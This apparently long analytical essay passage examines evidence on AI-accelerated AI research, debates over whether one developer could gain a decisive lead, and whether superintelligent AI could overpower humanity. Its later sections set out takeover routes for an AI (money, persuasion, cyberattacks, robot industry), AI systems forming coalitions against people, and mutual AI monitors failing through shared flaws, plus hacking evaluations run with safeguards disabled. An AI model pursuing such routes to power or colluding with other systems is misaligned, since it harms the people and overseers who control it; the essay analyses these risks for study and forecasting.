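These estimated success rates vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth paying for. At customer prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in the November figures. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

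The 46% covers only the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to agents, and they presumably kept many of the unsuitable ones for themselves. The task lengths are estimates. In the September data, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was unclear. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

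By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research and development that AI completes under only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of the company's approved code had already risen from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The gap between the two figures suggests that code is a poor measure of research, because an AI can write most of a program while a person decides what the program should do, tests it and corrects the mistakes.

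Even automating 26% of the work would not by itself speed up research very much. If AI did that part instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the company would finish its work 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be bigger, since AI also helps people with the rest, or smaller, if much of the automated work is extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He had already questioned the idea of an intelligence explosion in his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) added data from OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives September's best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Naam calculates that the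 horizon in actual work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which makes the benchmark estimate 133 and 177 times too long. For comparable models, he finds that the benchmark estimates are still 33 and 41 times too long. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Naam's figures are good evidence that AI is unreliable at real research tasks, but they make it look less useful than it is. At OpenAI, success falls only from 46% to 35% when tasks become twice as long. Because the decline is so gradual, agents reach 80% success only on very short tasks, yet they still complete a third of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. Such an agent can save a lot of time if its users can quickly tell good results from bad ones. Some real tasks are also impossible as specified, so no worker could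 reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic has not released comparable data, which he calls irresponsible.

### Whether progress has become faster

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most direct evidence so far that AI has sped up AI progress. METR used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Anthropic's score has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

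Readers cannot check that attribution because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public evidence also allows a less dramatic reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user's set of replotted charts, shows that METR's data fit quite well with one large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. That would still be a considerable speed-up. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see the jump and no lasting acceleration, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores also raise the estimate of 1.6 times to about 1.9.

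If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

1. **From overall progress to software.** AI improves through more computing power for training and through better software. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for doubts about AI's part in the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
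2. **From software to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. **From the start of the speed-up to today.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

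Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to her result. But her estimate relies heavily on the second step. If software progress were proportional to labour, two to three times as much labour would have been enough to begin with. She compares the tenfold figure to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to a researcher with the equivalent of ten colleagues, because ten people get in one another's way.

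Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in a securities filing in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some components. People remained involved in the research. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

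Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave AI more credit the following month. In an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a large contribution from AI might only keep progress steady. For the period up to October, the report is better evidence because it relies on a measured index.

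Google DeepMind's result may differ from Anthropic's because the companies use AI differently or because their indices differ. Either way, Google DeepMind is an example of partial automation without a measurable acceleration.

### Whether the acceleration would continue

Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, which is well short of an intelligence explosion. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), summarises the case that a much larger speedup could follow. It presents a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and more than twenty other researchers. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

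Their argument starts from the fact that only thousands of researchers develop the most advanced AI. Once AI can match them, a single company could create a workforce equal to millions of top researchers by running many copies at once. These copies would then help build better successors. Chan and his co-authors believe that preliminary evidence suggests this loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks.

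*"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) describes one scenario in which a year's advances take only weeks. If they took four weeks, progress would be thirteen times as fast as normal, compared with the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. The scenario therefore depends on a theory of what happens after full automation, which no company has reached. The scenario's authors call an explosion far from certain. They say that limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and long training runs could each prevent it.

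They also cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's trend gives a similar date. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would pass 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, by June 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But METR's trend describes tasks with checkable answers and a 50% success rate, so Naam's doubts about real research apply fully to this forecast.

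Researchers disagree about what would happen after AI research is automated. In interviews for a study published in March 2026, 20 of 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI agents to develop gradually from assistants into autonomous developers, but their predictions differed after that point, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. The sample was small, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured.

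Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on a loop that Tom Davidson of Forethought divides into stages. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what the Anthropic findings reveal about each:

- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** A moderate improvement in Anthropic's AI brought a large increase in labour, so Davidson now considers this stage much stronger than he used to.
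- **More labour increases the total research effort.** Labour is of little use if researchers lack the chips to run their experiments. The doubling at Anthropic refutes the view that this bottleneck would prevent any large speed-up, but Davidson always thought it more likely to appear later on.
- **More research effort produces better AI.** Some of the recent speed-up may have come from progress simply getting easier, for instance because reinforcement learning worked so well. Davidson takes this as a sign that research effort pays off slightly more than he had thought.

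He concludes that AI will automate AI research sooner than he expected. He has changed his mind less about whether an explosion would follow, and still considers one "far from inevitable". METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Anthropic's doubling also happened while AI companies were still adding computing power, and they would add little during a software intelligence explosion. Some new algorithms might work only in training runs larger than anyone has tried, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep enlarging its runs to find them.

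## Would an explosion leave one AI or one developer far ahead of all others?

If AI research keeps accelerating at one company, it will probably accelerate at rival companies too. One developer would pull far ahead only if it got through most of its explosion before the others began theirs, or if it made progress they could not copy. The leading developers currently seem to be within months of one another, a gap that would matter a great deal if takeoff lasted a week but very little if it lasted twenty years.

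### Bostrom's argument from speed

Bostrom made the case for a single leader in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his reasoning, which starts from past technology races. In the examples he gives, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. A project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its abilities are far enough beyond everyone else's, and how far it gets before the runner-up starts depends on the length of the takeoff. With Bostrom's three lengths, as *Superintelligence 6* gives them, a rival six months behind would be in these positions:

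| Takeoff | Duration | The rival when the leader reaches superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days | Has not started its own takeoff |
| Moderate | Months or years | Anywhere from not yet started to nearly finished |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Almost level with the leader |

Bostrom adds that a rival can fall far behind even if it starts before the leader has finished. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in ability in eight months, then again in four, two, one, a half and a quarter. A rival follows the same course one month later.

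| Months since the leader started | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 4 | 3.4 | 1.2 times |
| 14 | 8 | 5.7 | 1.4 times |
| 15 | 16 | 8 | 2 times |
| 15.75 | 64 | 13.5 | 4.8 times |

The rival is never more than a month behind, but by the end the leader's AI is almost five times as able.

The argument is strong if takeoff lasts days, but today's methods make that unlikely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that many people in the early 2010s imagined an AI that improved by rewriting its own program, without long training runs. Large language models need those runs, so a takeoff based on them would last months or years, and several projects could go through it at once. The outcome would then depend on how much progress the leader could make in a few months, and on whether it could keep its lead.

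### What a three-month lead contains

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both work at today's pace. A then builds an AI that makes its research ten times as fast, and B reaches the same stage three months later. In those three months, A has made progress that would have taken 30 months at today's pace. B now speeds up too, but needs another three months to reach the point where A already is, so A's lead is still three months by the calendar. If A's research were only twice as fast, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic, A would be ahead by the progress made in six months at today's pace.

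This calculation assumes that B learns nothing from A. Contact between the companies can shrink the lead a lot:

| What happens | A's lead when B speeds up tenfold, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|
| B gets nothing from A | 30 |
| B buys access to A's AI, which lets it work at four times today's pace | 7.5 |
| Half of A's new ideas reach B at once, through publications or departing staff | 5 |
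| Both companies get the same research tools on the same day | 3 |
| B steals A's latest model and has the chips to run it | About 0 |

If half of A's ideas leak, for example, B makes one month of progress per month on its own and gets five more from A. B therefore covers its original three-month deficit in two weeks, while A makes only five more months of progress.

Copying may take longer than this. A reader of KatjaGrace's summary asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not simply run it. Another reader replied that the code might suit only the leader's hardware, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing.

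A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. If B has too few to exceed five times today's pace, A's lead keeps growing after B has sped up, from 30 months of progress to 60 half a year later. Chips also limit the number of competitors. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect that only states with large data centres and chip plants could build superintelligence, which leaves the United States with its allies, and possibly China. They think a state would get a decisive military advantage only from an extremely rapid leap, because gradual progress would let other states keep up. Rivals who saw such a leap coming could attack the leader's data centres before the leap was complete.

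### Yudkowsky and Hanson on local growth

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate in 2008 about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. ("Foom" is their word for such a jump.) Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, with most innovations spreading to many competitors.

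According to Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, Hanson argued that the economy is already full of feedback loops, but none has let one group take over the world. For instance, a larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport creates larger markets. He thought few people would believe a company that claimed it would soon dominate most industries because it had found a set of tools that improve one another. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart tried something similar in 1962, when he set out to build tools for improving human thought. His ideas were influential, but his team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

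Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had improved too small a part of the process. Copying and pasting saves a writer some typing, but the writer's brain still has to come up with good sentences. If an AI improves one of its components by 50%, and that component accounts for 5% of its performance, the whole AI gets only 2.5% better. If the component accounts for half, the AI gets 25% better and is much more likely to find the next improvement.

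He applied the same arithmetic to companies. A company that produces only 1% of the progress it uses gains just 0.5% by becoming 50% more productive, so it will not pull far ahead of the world. Yudkowsky therefore agreed with Hanson about ordinary companies. They disagreed about whether an AI could do for itself the work that now takes thousands of outside engineers.

Hanson doubted that one AI or developer would get far ahead of all the others. He thought a mind depends mostly on its content, meaning what it knows and can do, and much less on its basic design. He compared minds to cities. Someone could plan a city with better roads and pipes than New York's, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies in what has accumulated in it. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzee and human brains have much the same parts, so a few changes in design can matter enormously. He added that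 there may be other general tricks, like the scientific method, for acquiring content faster.

Hanson also argued that the rewards for going first have shrunk over history. The first lineages with human brains replaced everyone else. When farming spread, the invading farmers contributed only about 20–50% of the later population in the places he cites. Western Europe started the Industrial Revolution, but he estimates that its share of the world's descendants has grown by a factor of less than 2.5 since 1500. He argues that this trend should continue, mainly because people have become better at copying one another and economies depend more on their neighbours.

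The number of descendants a group leaves is a poor measure of its dominance, since a few European states ruled much of the world without replacing most of its people. But there were several such states, and they limited one another's power, which supports Hanson's doubts about a single winner. AI development has also fit his view so far, with several companies advancing at a similar pace using similar chips and published methods. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which is about the period after AI can do most of the research itself.

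### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Bostrom in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group earns more by selling an invention than by keeping it to itself, and a group that keeps it will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

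One reader objected that a project would not need to outproduce the whole economy if it could defeat the world's armies. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a very rich company was more likely to lose its assets to a government than to conquer one. His figure depends on the size of the team, so a project that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same scale.

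In 2018 he gave a more general argument that there would be no sudden jump, because a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and have almost as much impact. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the most powerful ones exist, and the first company to build a powerful AI would face competitors who already had something nearly as good.

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is still very fast. By his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles in some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. He expects AI to change the world sooner than people who predict a sudden jump do, because they expect AI to have little effect until the jump.

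He regards human evolution as the best argument against his view. Human brains are only about three times larger than chimpanzee brains, but humans are vastly better at technology. If the last AI before the breakthrough were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the breakthrough would be a sudden jump. He answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at technology, whereas companies try to make every AI system useful.

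Progress since 2018 fits Christiano's account, because companies have sold increasingly useful systems long before any could do all AI research. But the spread of AI depends on companies continuing to sell it, and a company might decide that its best model was worth more for its own research than as a product. Christiano also grants that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that a sudden change in the value of resources could favour a small group. If AI research ability became the most valuable thing in the world overnight, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

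### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted for the sake of argument that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world. His argument was:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 30 years has been enough for world domination. The Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910.
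2. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years contains as much progress.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length.
4. A project could keep its lead for several years by hoarding its ideas.

On the last point, he argued that spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Investors also let AI companies lose money for years, so the leader would not have to sell its best ideas.

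By this standard, a three-month lead would be enough only if progress were 120 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's example uses a six-month lead, which he says would be worth 15 to 150 years, although his multipliers give 5 to 50.

He later withdrew the fourth step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if each project relies entirely on its own ideas, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

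If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, faster public research speeds up its rivals too. The leader's technological lead then grows only slightly, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Similarly, if companies A and B get the same tools on the same day, B covers its old three-month deficit in nine days. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead in such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

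A reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas, which doesn't shrink, and Kokotajlo thought it might. But the correction weakens the argument either way, because a lead in ideas that grows only slightly never grows to 30 years of progress.

In his revised view, the answer depends on how concentrated research is. He thinks that doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky's arithmetic leads to a similar conclusion, since a company gains on the rest of the world only through its own progress.

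### The gaps between developers in late 2026

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of three months for October 2025, and Epoch AI found a gap of four months for early 2026.

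Open-weight models appear to be further behind closed models in cybersecurity than they are overall. Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Other tests can show the opposite. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity, where it matched a closed model from February 2026, than overall, where it matched one from December 2025.

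The overall gap has therefore stayed at three or four months. If the best models have been improving faster, as METR's findings suggest, a gap of that length now represents more progress, like the growing distance between Kokotajlo's cars.

These figures may understate how far ahead a leader could get in an explosion. They cover only public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. Rivals can also catch up by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. They would lose much of that help if the leader did not release its best systems.

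The leading developers have reached some major results at almost the same time. OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26, 2026. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an unreleased Claude model had found the core of a separate refutation on October 16. In December, the companies reported in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

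This is good evidence that neither company was far ahead in mathematical research, even with its secret models. It is weaker evidence about their ability to automate AI research, where small differences could grow. If Anthropic kept up its doubled pace for a year while a competitor stayed at the old pace, Anthropic would gain a year of progress on that competitor.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He imagines the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than a decade. At that speed, a one-year lead would amount to more than ten years of military progress, and a three-month lead to more than two and a half. Whether a state or an AI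 could turn such a lead into physical power is a separate question.

### A close race can still leave people behind

Suppose ten companies each have a superintelligent AI, and the last is a week behind the first. None of the ten can dominate the other nine, so none has a decisive strategic advantage. But each is far more capable than any person, and together they are far more capable than humanity.

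KatjaGrace notes that this need not lead to a takeover, because different owners may control the systems and use them for different purposes. Most technologies have spread this way. Divided ownership protects people from AI only as long as the owners stay in control. In the discussion below his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems that form a coalition and overthrow the existing order, as human revolutionaries might. The systems could be evenly matched, since the coalition needs a lead only over people.

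Competition between AI systems protects people only if some of the capable systems act on people's behalf. If two AI systems fight over a country's power stations to power their own computers, the residents lose their electricity whichever system wins. The residents have a chance of keeping it if a third system of similar ability is defending their supply.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed an arrangement of this kind in a 2007 talk, which a reader of KatjaGrace's post transcribed. He said that people would probably be too slow to monitor advanced AI, but that AI systems could monitor one another under a constitution that also protected people's rights. He also said each system would have an interest in stopping any other that broke the law. For this to work, enough of the systems would have to enforce the rules protecting people as well as those protecting AI systems from one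 another, and the systems would have to fail independently. If ten companies trained their models in similar ways on similar data, all ten models could have the same flaw, and the monitors might then help the system they were supposed to stop.

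## Would far greater intelligence be enough to overpower humanity?

An AI that could outthink every person alive might still run on computers that people own, power and repair. To overpower humanity, it would have to use its intelligence to gain control of money, weapons, factories and power stations. It might do that with help from people it paid, persuaded or deceived. Without their help, it would need an industry that robots run and expand on their own, which nobody has built.

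### The comparison with other animals

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide. No gorilla could have planned for rifles or logging companies. Vinge's remark about rabbits relies on the same comparison. If AI surpassed people as far as people surpass other animals, it might defeat people in ways they would never think of.

However, intelligence did not give humans this power quickly. People had roughly their present brains for more than 100,000 years before they built the first cities, and for most of that time they were fairly rare animals that hunted with spears. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from people who lived before farming, but they can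 alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools, and AI can be one of those tools.

An AI would not have to repeat this history, because during training it learns much of what humanity has written down. But training would not give it the equipment to use that knowledge. A physicist stranded on an island may know how a power station works and still have no electricity. The comparison with animals is good evidence that intelligence can eventually lead to power, but weak evidence that it would do so within months.

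Aschenbrenner gives a faster example in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another part of *Situational Awareness*. Hernán Cortés and about 500 Spaniards conquered an Aztec empire of several million people in the early 1500s, and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire with about 300. Aschenbrenner credits their better technology and their cunning in strategy and diplomacy, and thinks superintelligence might have a similar advantage.

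Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire in about two years, but he had tens of thousands of local allies who resented Aztec rule, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. His success suggests that a small group can defeat a large one if it finds enough people willing to fight on its side. An AI without robots would depend on such allies even more than Cortés did, because he and his men could do some of the fighting themselves.

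### Speed, copies and coordination

Software has some advantages that no group of people can match. Aschenbrenner projects that by 2027, the computers available for running AI could produce about a trillion tokens an hour (a token is a word or part of a word). He assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The computers would do as much thinking as nearly 170 million people working day and night. He rounds this up to 200 million and sets half of the computers aside for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of 100 million people.

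A company could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Aschenbrenner's example is a million copies that each think a hundred times as fast as a person, and so do a year's thinking in less than four days. If a government took a week to agree on a response to a crisis, each copy would have the equivalent of almost two years to plan.

Copying also avoids repeated training. A country that wants a thousand more skilled negotiators has to teach each of them for years, while a company can train one AI and copy it. The copies could share everything they learned. They might also coordinate better than people, because they could exchange their full working notes and would have no careers to protect.

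The number of AI copies could grow very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it does about ten times as much work as a year earlier. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI workers of a given ability by 25 every year. At that rate, a workforce equal to 100,000 human researchers would match the world's ten million researchers in about 17 months, and everyone alive in about three and a half years.

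All these figures measure thinking. A hundred million brilliant planners would still have to get somebody or something to carry out their plans.

### Routes from thought to power

An AI could try to acquire power in several ways, each of which runs into different obstacles.

| Route | What the AI could gain | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Income from trading or selling services, which pays for staff, computers and land | Banks can freeze its accounts, and governments can seize its property |
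| Persuasion | Help from voters, officials or its own developers | People compare notes, distrust the source and have interests of their own |
| Cyber operations | Information, money or more computers to run on | Defenders can repair weaknesses and disconnect machines |
| New technology | Weapons or other inventions that nobody can counter yet | Somebody has to build and test them |
| Robot-run industry | Labour that does not depend on people | People have to build the first robots, and can see the factories growing |

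The routes are more dangerous in combination. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent AI could overthrow the US government even without robots, by hacking, persuading generals and voters, outcompeting whole countries, and paying people to make weapons it had designed. Some of the early steps might look like ordinary business. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a company at the technological frontier that buys up rare minerals, or the best sites for power plants, before anyone else recognises their value. An AI that controlled such a company would already have thousands of people working for it, and most of them might not know or care who made the decisions.

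In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that no perfectly worded message could make soldiers, officials or citizens act against their core interests. If people suspected that a message came from an enemy's AI, they would probably resist harder. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI could talk a whole country into surrender, but a weaker one to the idea that it could gain help by paying good salaries, or by lying to a few people with useful access about what they are helping to do.

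Each of these routes also depends on how people deploy the AI. Suppose a brilliant system runs only when someone asks it a question, on a computer without a network connection, and keeps no memory afterwards. It could not earn money or organise followers unless it first persuaded someone to change that setup. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as conditions alongside capability. They argue that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that an exceptional score on a cognitive task is not evidence for the whole path. Companies already sell AI agents with considerable autonomy and access, so the need for these conditions protects people less than it did when AI systems were only chatbots.

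### The evidence from hacking tests

Cyber operations are the route with the most direct evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models can plan and carry out a whole attack on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert 20 hours by the institute's estimate.

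The AI Security Institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, without human help.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
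| Simulated network | Small and weakly defended | A research company with stronger security |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Successful runs | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports a median cost of about $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra success. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The two newer models did original security research, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools.

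The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started almost like an attacker who was already inside the network, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most company networks, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. But the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves a test might have been able to do more.

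Challenges that use real software and hardware are harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on such challenges. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite".

Many attacks outside the lab don't need elite skills. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Software makers had responded to the growing threat by issuing patches at record rates. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks that used AI, but it found that none of the weaknesses involved were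 new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

An AI that can break into a company for $168 could try thousands of companies for the price of a house. That would make it much easier for the AI to steal money or find computers on which to run copies of itself, but it would still be a long way from controlling a country. Weisiger points out that cyberattacks can't reliably reach systems that have no connection to outside networks, and that Russia has not managed to disable Ukrainian society with them, despite having strong reasons to try. Future AI may do far better than Russia's hackers, but the owners of a hijacked computer can still unplug it once they notice. To keep the computer, an AI would need some power over its owners.

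### War against capable opponents

Weisiger's main argument is about war between countries, one of which has AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything. He expects that country to gain real advantages, but not a quick and total victory.

Part of his reasoning comes from game theory, where a sensible opponent avoids being predictable. The best rock-paper-scissors player wins only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random, and greater intelligence would not help. War leaves more room for reasoning, but it also depends partly on guessing what an opponent will do. Germany's victory over France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If their generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. A superhuman strategist might have chosen the same plan and would still have risked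 defeat.

Well-prepared defences also limit what intelligence can achieve. Modern armies spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time, so an attacker suffers heavy losses even on the easiest route. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Because fighting destroys so many weapons, an army directed by AI would need constant replacements, and the output of its factories would limit its success. An early military AI might also have odd blind spots, which a determined enemy would look for.

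Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle because they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single one that gets through can destroy a city. Weisiger concludes that no rational government would try to disarm a nuclear power by force, even with AI. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to change this, for example by inventing impenetrable missile defences. Weisiger's conclusion does depend on the weapons remaining easier to hide than to find, but a missile shield designed by a superintelligence would still require somebody to build thousands of interceptors.

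Finally, he argues that victory doesn't bring political control. The United States had overwhelming military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

Unlike the countries Weisiger has in mind, an AI acting on its own would have no cities that an enemy could threaten. If it had copies in thirty countries, a nuclear strike on them would kill people in those countries. Deterrence might therefore work less well against it. But it would start without an army, a tax system or any territory, and its largest data centres would be easy to find and cut off from the electricity grid. The lesson of Afghanistan applies only while the AI needs people to work for it. An AI with its own robots could ignore a hostile population that a human occupier would have to govern.

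### Ideas still have to be tested

New weapons and machines would have to come from research, and much research depends on physical experiments. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) examined AI's effects on research so far. They analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States.

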